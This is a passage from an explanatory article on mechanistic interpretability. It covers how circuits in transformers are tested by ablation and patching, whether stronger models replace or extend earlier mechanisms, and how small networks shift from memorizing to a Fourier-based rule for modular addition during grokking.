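# Do More Capable AI Models Replace Learned Mechanisms or Extend Them?

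## What counts as replacing a mechanism, and what counts as extending it?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called its parameters. Training adjusts these numbers little by little until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Engineers choose the training procedure but not the method the trained network uses to reach an answer, and they usually do not know what that method is. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of these methods, which researchers try to identify by recording and altering what happens inside the network.

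Many of the field's detailed results come from small models. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that if the same internal structures turn up in model after model, these results carry over to large models that nobody has examined. Otherwise, researchers have to start again with every model. Whether the structures recur depends partly on how networks improve. A network that gets better at a task may have refined its existing procedure, or it may have come to solve the task in a different way.

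### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all the language models behind today's chat assistants are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions in the text, so the vector at "she" can pick up information from a name three words earlier. An MLP works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, simple units that each add something to the vector when it contains a particular pattern. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes MLPs as often transforming features of the input and retrieving stored facts.

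Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector. They add to it, and the running total has the name residual stream:

stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. One run through the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. Because the total is a sum of contributions, a researcher can remove or replace one and see what changes downstream.

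### Circuits and the tests for them

A network's mechanism for a task is the internal process that turns an input into an answer. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts, with their connections, that accounts for most of its behaviour on the task. One much-studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads that OpenAI released in 2019. The circuit is for finishing sentences like "When Ann and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the bag to", where the right answer is Ann, the name that has occurred only once. As Rai and colleagues recount, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the model's success to 26 of its 144 heads and worked out what many of them do. Some attend to the right name and copy it to the output.

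Claims of this kind rest on interventions such as ablation, which disables part of a network to see how its behaviour changes. The simplest method is to set the part's output to zero. But the part may never output zero in normal use, and then the damage may come as much from giving the rest of the network an unfamiliar input as from losing the part. Researchers therefore often substitute the part's average output over many similar inputs, or its output on one other input. Averages can also mislead, because the part may never produce the average value. For example, if its outputs lie around a circle, their average lies at the centre.

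Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a model into another. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, give an example in which the researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves its internal values. The researcher then runs it on the same sentence about Germany, and repeats that run with one part's values replaced by those saved from the France run. If the answer moves from Berlin towards Paris, that part carries information the model uses to choose the capital. Putting a part's correct values into a run that would otherwise fail tests whether the part is enough to restore the answer, whereas corrupting its values in a run that would otherwise succeed tests whether the part is necessary for the answer.

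A faithfulness score puts a number on a whole circuit. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and asks how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives:

faithfulness = 100 × (circuit's logit for the right name − its logit for the wrong name) / (the same difference in the full model)

If the full model prefers "Ann" to "Tom" by 3.0 and the isolated circuit by 2.6, the score is 87%, the same as the original GPT-2 circuit's. But Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the score varies considerably with seemingly minor choices of method. When they ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of the parts, the median score rose well above 100%, so the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model does. Scores on single sentences varied widely around the average.

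Miller and colleagues do not attribute this to noise alone, because the choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. When everything outside the circuit is set to zero, the circuit must also detect that a name should come next, whereas averages over similar sentences already supply that information. Anyone comparing a weaker model with a stronger one should therefore ablate both in the same way, or a difference in method may be mistaken for a difference in mechanism.

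A good score also does not rule out that other parts of the network could do the same job. Barez and colleagues warn that a computation that contributes to an answer may be one of several that jointly produce it. They also mention the hydra effect, in which other parts of a network compensate for a part the researcher has disabled.

### Behaviour, algorithm and implementation

A network's behaviour, algorithm and implementation are easy to confuse. Its behaviour is the output it gives for each input. Its algorithm is the procedure that turns inputs into outputs, described separately from the parts that carry it out. Its implementation is those parts, meaning the particular heads and neurons in particular layers. Millière and Buckner place mechanistic interpretability at the level of the algorithm, and argue that behaviour alone is too little evidence to identify it, since a person and a model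 can pass the same test by quite different methods.

Different underlying processes can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realizability. One level down, different parts can carry out the same algorithm. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer when a model recalls a country's capital, meaning that swapping those heads' outputs changes the answer as predicted more than 90% of the time. In three models from one family, all at least 99.9% accurate, the set had three heads at 0.5 billion parameters, two at 1.5 billion and three at 3 billion. These differences in implementation do not follow model size, and they do not show that the algorithms differ, since two heads in one model may do the same work as three in another.

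A network may also have more than one correct description at the level of the algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and several candidate algorithms fitted the same network, by the field's own criteria. A finding that two models share an algorithm therefore means that one description passes the tests in both, though another might pass them too.

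### Two networks that add on a clock

Suppose two small networks learn to add hours on a 12-hour clock, so that 9 + 5 gives 2. Both train on 108 of the 144 ordered pairs of hours, and not on the other 36. One ends up with a lookup table, a mechanism that stores answers to particular inputs and fails on any others. The other ends up with a rule that adds the two numbers and subtracts 12 if the sum is above 12.

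Both networks answer all 108 training pairs correctly, so no test limited to those pairs can distinguish them. On the 36 held-out pairs, the network that uses the rule still gets every answer right, while the one that uses the table gets only about 3 right, by chance.

Ablation distinguishes the two networks even on pairs they both answer correctly, because the errors it causes depend on the algorithm each network uses. If the table's entry for 9 and 5 is disabled, that network loses one answer and keeps the other 107. If the step that subtracts 12 is disabled in the network with the rule, that network gets every pair whose sum is above 12 wrong, whether or not it saw the pair in training. Those are 78 of the 144 pairs, and it still gets the other 66 right.

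In real networks, a single neuron often takes part in storing or computing several unrelated things, so disabling it seldom removes just one entry. Held-out questions are also hard to find for language models because test items leak into training text, and Millière and Buckner note that paraphrased copies slip past the usual checks. If the table network had trained on all 144 pairs, there would be none left to hold out. It would behave exactly like the network with the rule, and only an intervention could distinguish them.

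### Five things that can happen to a mechanism

When we compare a weaker model whose mechanism for some task is known with a stronger model that does the task at least as well, we need to distinguish five outcomes.

| Outcome | What the stronger model does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Conserved | It uses the same algorithm, possibly in different parts of the network | Matching interventions have matching effects in both models |
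| Extended | It keeps the old algorithm and adds parts, cases or precision | Disabling the additions brings back the weaker model's performance and its typical errors; disabling the old core does serious damage |
| Outweighed | It still has the old mechanism, but another now contributes more to the answer | Disabling the newer mechanism brings back the old answers; disabling the old one costs little |
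| Replaced | It does the task by a different algorithm, and the old mechanism no longer contributes | Disabling the newer mechanism leaves nothing that does the task; no intervention finds the old one at work |
| Relocated | It does across steps of generated text what the weaker model did inside one forward pass | Accuracy falls when the model must answer at once; changing an intermediate result in the text changes the answer |

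The clock example shows how similar some of these cases can be. If the table network improves by storing the missing 36 pairs, its mechanism has been extended, even if its answers become perfect. If it learns the rule but keeps the table, disabling the rule will bring back the table's 108 correct answers, which shows that the table was only outweighed. If those answers do not return, the table has been replaced. Small networks trained on this kind of sum can move from stored answers to a rule long after they have fitted their training examples, which researchers call grokking. Rai and colleagues also cite studies that found mixed states, in which a model ran different algorithms in tandem on one task.

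"Replaced" is the hardest of the five to establish, because it includes a claim that something is absent. He and colleagues measured a similar asymmetry between certifying that a small set of heads is enough for a task and certifying that no smaller set would do. The first required finding one set that worked, which took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. The second required ruling out every smaller candidate, which took about 1,000 interventions for all the single heads of a model and 100,000 to 300,000 for all the pairs. Searching for traces of an old mechanism is hard for the same reason, and the traces may not be confined to one or two heads. In many reports of replacement, the old mechanism could turn out to be still present but outweighed.

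### When are two mechanisms the same?

All five outcomes presuppose a way of matching parts across models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which components of two models can correspond:

- Functional: they do the same job.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they occupy a similar place, either absolutely (layer 3 in both) or relatively (halfway up in both).
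- Relational: they connect to other parts in a similar way, as when one kind of head always reads from another kind in an earlier layer.
- Configurational: they correspond to a similar region or geometric structure in the models' weights or internal values.

Two models can match on one of these and differ on another. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect heads with the same function to have the same number, even in two models with the same design and training data. In Trott's own test on small models from the open Pythia family, heads that attend to the preceding token formed at closely matching times across models, but their locations matched much less.

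Trott treats function as the minimal standard and the other four as additional evidence. That seems right, but whether two mechanisms do "the same job" depends on how finely the job is described. The table and the rule both add hours on a clock, but only the rule does it by subtracting 12 from sums above 12. For a mechanism to count as conserved, the match has to hold under the finer description, which includes the steps of the algorithm. Position does not have to match, so a mechanism that has only moved to another layer still counts as conserved.

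### Different ways of becoming more capable

"Stronger model" covers several comparisons. A network can train for longer or on more data, or a developer can build one with more parameters. After pretraining, the long first phase of learning to predict text, a model can train further on instructions, feedback or problems with checkable answers. A model can also write more text before it answers.

A model that is trained for longer is still the same network with the same parts, so a researcher can ablate the same head early and late in training to test directly whether it still matters. Even then, the mechanism can change without the model becoming more capable. In one language model that He and colleagues followed, the smallest set of heads that met a strict threshold for sufficiency went from two heads to three and back to two over the second half of training, while accuracy held steady.

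A larger model is normally a second network, trained from scratch. Nothing was ever removed from it, so "replaced" can only mean that it lacks an algorithm the smaller network relied on. Networks of the same size can also differ simply because training started from different random numbers. He et al. tested five models that shared the GPT-2 small architecture and a training recipe and differed only in their random seed. For the task with the two names, all five needed two heads to meet the 90% standard, but at 95% some needed two and others three. Comparing one small network with one large one therefore cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the random seed.

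Training on more data changes which inputs a network has seen, and so which inputs can be used as a held-out test. More data often comes with longer training or a larger network, which makes the effect of the data hard to isolate.

Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, while allowing that other things, such as the prompt, could be added. Further training after pretraining fits this definition awkwardly, since it starts from parameters that already hold working mechanisms and may need only to adjust how much each contributes. The definition does not cover writing more text per answer, where the parameters can stay the same while the model runs the same circuits many more times, each time with its own earlier output as part of the input. Barez and colleagues point out that most methods for finding circuits explain the production of one particular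 token, and that behaviour which unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyse. Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, combine further training with more text, so a difference between such a model and its predecessor may come from changed parameters, longer text, or both.

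## How does a small network go from memorized answers to a general rule?

One of the best-documented changes of mechanism occurs in networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gives 120 − 113 = 7.

### Perfect recall long before generalization

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small two-layer transformers to fill in tables of such operations. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits or order, so the networks had to learn from the training equations how the symbols relate. For division modulo 97, they trained a network on half of the table and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy on the training equations came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the held-out equations until about step 100,000, and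 its accuracy on them took close to a million steps to reach the same level.

The delay before the network generalizes depends on how much of the table it trains on. For one operation, combining two rearrangements of five objects, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median delay by 40–50% when the network trained on 25–30% of the table. With much larger shares, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. On some operations, the network never generalized in the time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorized, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

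Weight decay also helped. It shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it away from zero. Compared with most of the other adjustments the group tried, weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed.

The delay is most pronounced on small tables like these. *Omnigrok* (2022) also reports it for images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was relatively weak there and appeared in a slightly non-standard set-up.

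A sudden jump in accuracy on new equations does not show whether the network has just learned a rule or has had one for a long time. Power and colleagues did find a hint of structure inside a network trained on modular addition. When they plotted its output weights, the numbers lay around a circle.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what the circle is for in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their main model was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It took two numbers and an equals sign as input and produced a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on about 3,830 of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers (30%) and tested it on the rest. Training ran for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs) with weight decay. Training accuracy soon reached 100%. Test accuracy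 stayed low at first, then climbed to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs.

The trained network adds by rotation, in four steps.

1. It turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the number n becomes the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113. The network represents this angle by its cosine and sine, which together make a Fourier feature. With k = 1, the numbers lie around the circle in order, and with k = 2 each step is twice as long, so that counting from 0 to 112 goes round twice.

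2. It combines the two angles into the angle of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A rotation by 113 steps is a whole number of turns and changes nothing, so the network doesn't need to subtract 113 separately.

3. It compares the result with every candidate answer c:

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

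   This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

4. It adds up these cosines over a few frequencies, giving each a weight, and the total is the logit for c.

The second step requires multiplying a function of a by a function of b. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the information it reads from a position by its attention weight on that position, and here both depend on the input numbers. Two of the four heads supplied such products, and the other two made the Fourier features larger.

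A small case shows why the network needs several frequencies. Take addition modulo 7, with a = 3 and b = 6, so that the right answer is 9 − 7 = 2. With frequency 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°. The number 3 becomes 154.3° and 6 becomes 308.6°. Their sum is 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the angle for 2. The candidates then score as follows:

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
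|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours, 1 and 3. Frequency 2 places those neighbours farther from the right answer on the circle, and adding its scores raises the gap to 1.60. Part of this increase comes from adding two scores instead of one, but the gap also grows relative to the top score, from 38% to 80%.

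With 113 numbers the problem is worse, because at any single frequency some wrong answer scores almost as high as the right one. The main model used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores rules it out.

### Checking that the network really works this way

Nanda et al. found the periodic pattern in every part of the network. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. These results are correlations, and ablation provides stronger evidence.

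These tests measure the loss, which training is meant to reduce. It is the average of −ln(probability given to the right answer), so it is zero for a network that is always certain of the right answer and about 4.7 for one that guesses evenly among 113 answers. The finished network's loss was 0.00000024. When the group removed everything from the logits except the terms for the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) through which the neurons' activity reaches the logits in this algorithm, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing. The five frequencies are therefore necessary and sufficient for the network's success.

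Four more networks, trained from different random seeds, learned the same algorithm. Each used only three or four frequencies, which varied from network to network. Networks without attention can also add by a different procedure, known as the Pizza algorithm.

Other operations give less uniform results. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. Subtraction produced number representations similar to those for addition, but an asymmetric output stage. Multiplication used all the frequencies about equally, whereas addition relies on a few.

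Multiplication may differ less from addition than this result suggests. Power and colleagues point out that multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime p is the same as adding modulo p − 1 with the numbers relabeled, so the two tasks are equivalent for a network given only arbitrary symbols. A wave that looks simple under the new labels looks scattered under the old ones. Furuta et al. also froze parts of a trained network and reused them for another operation. Number representations learned for addition hindered multiplication, but the layers after them sped it up when training data was scarce, and the same was true in the other direction. This is what we would expect if the two networks share an algorithm but label the numbers differently, though the experiment does not prove it.

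### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network relied on, they could go back through its training and look for the same frequencies at earlier stages. They used two measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only the terms for the key frequencies (and a constant). It shows how well the network would do if it used the general rule and nothing else.
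- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the researcher removes the key frequencies and keeps everything else. It shows how well the network would do on familiar questions without the general rule.

Excluded loss is based on the idea that memorized answers have no special relation to five particular frequencies. Removing those frequencies should disable the rule but hardly affect the memorized answers. The two measures divide the main model's training into three phases.

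| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During memorization, the network learns its training pairs without using the frequencies it will later depend on. If those frequencies are removed at this stage, it still answers the training pairs correctly.

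During circuit formation, the network still answers the training pairs correctly and still fails on the others. But the rotation circuit is growing, and the network depends on it more and more even for the training pairs, which is why excluded loss rises. The circuit would already do well on unseen pairs by itself, but the remaining memorizing components add noise to the logits on pairs they have not stored, and this noise outweighs the rotation circuit's output. If researchers manually remove the noise, the network generalizes earlier than it would on its own.

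In cleanup, the remaining memorizing components disappear and test accuracy jumps. Weight decay seems to drive this by favouring the rotation circuit, which can do the same job with smaller weights. The sum of the squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup.

The network therefore learns the general rule before it removes the memorized answers. Both mechanisms are present for thousands of epochs, and the balance between them shifts gradually. Test accuracy jumps suddenly at the end of this process, so a researcher who saw only the accuracy curve would date the change of mechanism to the wrong phase.

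Excluded loss also helps show whether the rule replaces the memorized answers or only outweighs them. It stays high to the end of training. If the memorized answers were only outweighed, removing the rule would let them work again, and the loss would be low. The rule may only outweigh them for a while in the middle of circuit formation. By the end of cleanup, the evidence for replacement is about as strong as such evidence gets, because the rest of the network neither does the task nor helps the rule do it.

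This evidence has limits. Nanda et al. described what remains when the key frequencies are removed, but not the memorizing mechanism itself. If some of the memorized answers were stored in those same frequencies, excluded loss would count them as part of the rule. The original measures also require knowing the finished network's key frequencies. A version that calculates excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and takes the highest gave broadly similar curves. Neither version predicts when the jump will come.

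The sequence also depends on the conditions of training. All five networks with the main set-up had finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. With 60% or more of the pairs in training, the network generalized at once. With 10% or 20%, it had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. It also did not generalize without weight decay or another restraint on the weights, and excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the rotation circuit never formed. Yet the million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues speculate that instabilities in some training runs can have an effect similar to that of weight decay, so weight decay may not be essential in every set-up.

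### Why the waves appear

Reverse engineering a finished network shows that it uses cosines and sines, but not why training arrives at them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, address this in a simpler network with no attention: one hidden layer of 512 neurons, which adds modulo 23. Each neuron has one input weight and one output weight for every number. After training, the weights of each neuron follow a wave of a single frequency:

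input weight for number n = α cos(wn + φ)

output weight for number n = β cos(wn + ψ)

Here α and β are the heights of the waves, and φ and ψ are their phases, or how far each wave is shifted. In the trained network, ψ is always twice φ.

The doubling has a simple explanation if the neuron squares its input. (The real neurons used a different function, but when the group substituted squaring after training, accuracy stayed at 100%.) The neuron adds the input weights for a and b and squares the total. Squaring a wave doubles its angle, so the result contains a wave in a + b with a shift of 2φ. An output wave with the same shift lines up with it, and the neuron's contribution to the logit for c is proportional to

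cos²(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ)]

The first term in the brackets is the one from Nanda's algorithm, which peaks at the right answer. The other two are noise that depends on φ. Across the neurons that share a frequency, the phases are spread evenly around the circle, so the noise terms cancel while the first term adds up. He, Wang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among neurons that are each unreliable.

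The factor in front still makes the scores imperfect. In an idealized network with all frequencies equally represented, the total score is proportional to −1, plus p/2 if c is the right answer, plus p/4 if c equals 2a or 2b. In the example modulo 7, with a = 3 and b = 6, the right answer 2 scores 2.5. The numbers 6 (twice 3) and 5 (twice 6, less 7) score 0.75, and the rest score −1. The right answer still has clearly the highest score, and training can widen the gap by making the weights larger.

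At the start of training, each neuron's weights are random, which means that they are a mixture of all the frequencies. He, Wang and colleagues show that if these weights are small, each frequency in each neuron at first develops independently of the rest. Its growth depends on its height and on its misalignment D = 2φ − ψ:

growth rate of α ≈ 2p αβ cos D

growth rate of β ≈ p α² cos D

The closer D is to zero, the faster the wave grows. D also moves towards zero, and moves faster when the wave is larger. A small initial advantage therefore grows until one frequency dominates the neuron. For squaring neurons whose frequencies all start at the same height, the group proved that the frequency with the smallest initial misalignment dominates with high probability. They found the same pattern in the neurons used in practice, along with small traces of other frequencies.

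This explains why Nanda's networks are regular in some ways and arbitrary in others. Training on the task tends to produce waves, and the random starting weights determine which frequencies a particular neuron ends up with. The proofs do not cover transformers, so applying them to Nanda's model is an extrapolation.

### Two accounts of the memorizing phase

He, Wang and colleagues also divide grokking into three phases, but with different boundaries. They trained on 75% of the pairs with stronger weight decay. In the first phase, the network memorized its training pairs and reached about 70% accuracy on the test pairs. That figure overstates what it had learned, because the network treats a + b and b + a alike, and most test pairs appeared in the training set in reverse order. It failed completely on pairs that were new in both orders. The network generalized over the next two phases. In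 the second, the weights kept growing while weight decay pruned the weaker frequencies from each neuron, and test loss dropped sharply. In the third, from about step 10,000, weight decay dominated and the remaining errors slowly disappeared.

The important disagreement is about what the network has learned by the end of memorization. In Nanda's account, the network is not yet using the key frequencies, and the general circuit develops alongside a separate store of answers. In the 2026 account, each neuron already shows the beginnings of its single wave, obscured by other frequencies. He, Wang and colleagues call this a "perturbed Fourier solution", and the network generalizes by cleaning it up. If so, the change is closer to an extension than a replacement, because the network refines an imprecise version of the mechanism it already has.

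Both accounts may be right about their own networks. Nanda's network learned the rule from 30% of a large table, while He, Wang and colleagues trained theirs on 75% of a small one. Nanda's transformers generalized without the delay when trained on that much of their table, which suggests that plentiful data favours the wave solution from the start. The groups also measured different things. He, Wang and colleagues tracked how concentrated and how well aligned the waves in the weights were. They did not run the more direct test, which is to remove the dominant frequencies partway through training and check whether the memorized answers survive. If the answers survived, the network would have a separate store that the rule later replaces, as in Nanda's model. If they were lost, the memorized answers and the general rule would share a mechanism from early on.

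## When does the general rule win, and do larger networks favour it?

In Nanda's network, weight decay seemed to favour the rotation circuit because the circuit could produce the same answers as memorization with smaller weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea into a theory of when a network moves from memorized answers to a general rule.

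### Circuit efficiency

A network that already answers every training example correctly can still lower its loss. If it makes its logits larger, the right answer gets a probability closer to 1. Larger logits usually require larger weights, and weight decay pushes the weights down. In effect, training minimizes

loss on the training examples + (α/2) × sum of the squared weights

where α is the strength of the weight decay. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. When two circuits both give the right answers on the training examples, training can reduce the total by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

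As the number of training examples grows, a memorizing circuit needs larger weights to keep its logits at the same level, because it has to store something for nearly every new example. A circuit that implements a general rule already covers the new examples, so it doesn't need larger weights.

Varma and colleagues argue that grokking needs three conditions: the network can learn both a general circuit and a memorizing one, the general circuit is more efficient, and it takes longer to learn. They checked this in a simulation with two ready-made sets of answers, where training could adjust only how strongly each set contributed. With all three conditions, test loss fell after a delay, as in grokking. When they made the general set less efficient than the memorizing one, its contribution never grew. When both contributions could grow equally fast, test loss fell along with training loss.

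### A toy calculation of the critical dataset size

Suppose that storing one answer with a logit of 1 takes one unit of squared weight, and that the general rule takes 1,200 units to produce the same logit on every pair. A table of D training examples then takes D units, so it needs as much squared weight as the rule when D = 1,200, the critical dataset size in this example. With 600 examples the table needs half as much as the rule, and with 3,600 it needs three times as much.

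The network can also use both. Let r be the logit that the rule contributes and t the logit that the table contributes. If doubling a circuit's weights doubles its logits, then the cost of each circuit grows with the square of its logit:

total cost = 1,200 r² + D t²

On the training examples, only the sum r + t affects the loss. For any given sum, the cost is lowest when

r / t = D / 1,200

The rule therefore contributes three quarters of the logit with 3,600 examples and a third with 600. On an unseen pair, the rule supports the right answer, while the table may support a wrong one as strongly as it supports its stored answers. The rule then wins if r is larger than t, which happens when D is above 1,200. The rule's share of the logit grows gradually with the data, but accuracy on unseen pairs jumps at this critical size. The strength of the weight decay cancels out of the calculation,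 so the critical size should be the same for any nonzero weight decay.

In this example the weaker mechanism never disappears, so in the terms used here it is outweighed rather than replaced. Varma and colleagues proved a more general result for circuits that give identical logits on the training examples. Suppose that doubling the weights multiplies the logits by 2^κ. (In a plain MLP without constant terms, κ is the number of layers.) If κ is below 2, the penalty on large weights leaves every circuit with some weight. If κ is 2 or more, strengthening a strong circuit adds no more to that penalty than strengthening a weak one, so the most efficient circuit takes all the weight and replaces the others.

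### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

To test the theory, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113. They first measured the efficiency of the two kinds of circuit separately. Networks trained on random answers could only memorize, and as the number of examples grew, they needed larger weights to produce the same logits. Networks that relied almost entirely on the rotation algorithm did not need larger weights for larger training sets. However, efficiency varied a lot with the random seed, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than the general ones.

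If the critical size exists, removing examples should reverse grokking, an effect that Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole table, then continued training them on small subsets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds for each size. Below a certain size, accuracy on the pairs the networks no longer trained on fell to nearly zero, although they still got every remaining training pair right. The drop was sharp and came at almost the same size regardless of the strength of weight decay. Removing data also lowered test accuracy in nine other tasks, in many cases to nearly zero.

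In ungrokking, a network forgets the general rule because it no longer has enough examples to favour the rule over the table. This can happen without new material replacing the old. A network that has switched from the table to the rule can therefore switch back with further training.

Near the critical dataset size, the theory says that either one circuit can take over or the network can settle on a mixture and generalize only partly, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They looked for it in 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs. At least six runs ended in a clear mixture, and many others passed through one. In a run with 1,532 pairs, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more, and then rose to 100%. The group suspects that the network had learned a more efficient version of the rule.

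These experiments also show that there is no single critical dataset size. Starting from random weights, one network needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70% test accuracy. Networks that already had the rule kept that level of accuracy with 800–1,000. Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept" for this reason. The mechanism a network ends up with depends on what it had learned before, as well as on which mechanism is more efficient. In comparisons on small datasets, networks that started with the rule always reached a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so training from scratch had not found the best solution available.

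### Varying network size and data together

Varma and colleagues kept the size of their networks fixed. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) also trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113, but they varied the width, which is the length of the vector at each position.

Wider networks needed less data to generalize. A network of width 64 reached nearly perfect accuracy on unseen pairs after training on 3,000 pairs, whereas one of width 32 needed 4,000. Wider networks could also memorize more, as Huang and colleagues confirmed by training them on random answers. The critical dataset size falls with width and the capacity to memorize rises, which gives four regimes:

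| Amount of training data | What happens | Name |
|---|---|---|
| More than the network can memorize | It memorizes part of the data, then in some runs starts to generalize, and accuracy rises on both old and new pairs | Progression |
| Within its capacity, but well below the critical size | It memorizes everything and never generalizes | Ungrokking |
| Within its capacity and near the critical size | It memorizes everything and later generalizes partly | Semi-grokking |
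| Within its capacity and above the critical size | It memorizes everything and later generalizes fully | Grokking |

Huang and colleagues use "ungrokking" more loosely than Varma's group, since their networks in that regime never had the rule to lose.

Progression and grokking have different causes. In progression, the network cannot store all its training answers, so it can lower its training loss only by finding a rule. The total size of its weights grows as it generalizes. In grokking, the network already gets the training answers right. It changes mechanism because the new one works with smaller weights, so their total size falls.

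A larger network can therefore do worse than a smaller one. With 2,600 training pairs, accuracy on unseen pairs first rose with width, fell to zero between widths 24 and 40, and then partly recovered. This is an example of double descent, in which error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows. The small networks had too little room to memorize everything, while the middle ones had enough room for the table but too little data to favour the rule. The dip was smaller with 3,000 pairs, and with 4,000 or 5,000 accuracy rose with width without a dip.

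Adding examples that follow no rule delayed generalization much further. Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 addition examples with 3,000–6,000 subtraction examples that had random answers. Networks then had to be about 1,570 times larger to generalize on addition than when they were trained on addition alone. The researchers think a network this large can store all the random answers and still have parameters left for the rule. Giving the two tasks separate parameters reduced the size needed, which supports this explanation.

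But Huang and colleagues inferred the mechanism from accuracy on unseen pairs and did not look for the rotation circuit inside the networks. They also did not measure whether the rule becomes more efficient relative to the table as width grows. Some of the smaller networks may have generalized with more training, since Varma's runs could stay at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing.

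### A race between memorizing and generalizing

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) asked which mechanism a network learns first. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head on division modulo a prime p, using half of the division table for training and the other half for testing. The networks ranged in width from 10 to 1,000, or from about 5,500 to 32 million parameters for p = 113. The main experiment used ten primes from 97 to 139, ten random seeds for each combination of prime and width, and up to 5,000 epochs of training.

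To test whether a network memorizes first as soon as it has room for the whole training set, Song and Ye measured how much their networks could store when trained on random data. They found a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter. For p = 113, the training set has 6,328 examples. Each answer takes about 6.85 bits to specify, since the network chooses among 115 tokens, so the whole set takes about 43,300 bits. A network needs roughly 55,000 parameters to store that much.

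Yet networks well above this size could still generalize with no delay. With p = 107 and width 62, a network has room for nearly three times its training set, and at least one of the ten seeds showed no delay. At widths 64 and 66, all ten seeds had a delay, though the shortest lasted only one or two epochs. (Song and Ye count a network size as consistently grokking only if every seed reaches 99% training accuracy before it reaches 98% test accuracy.)

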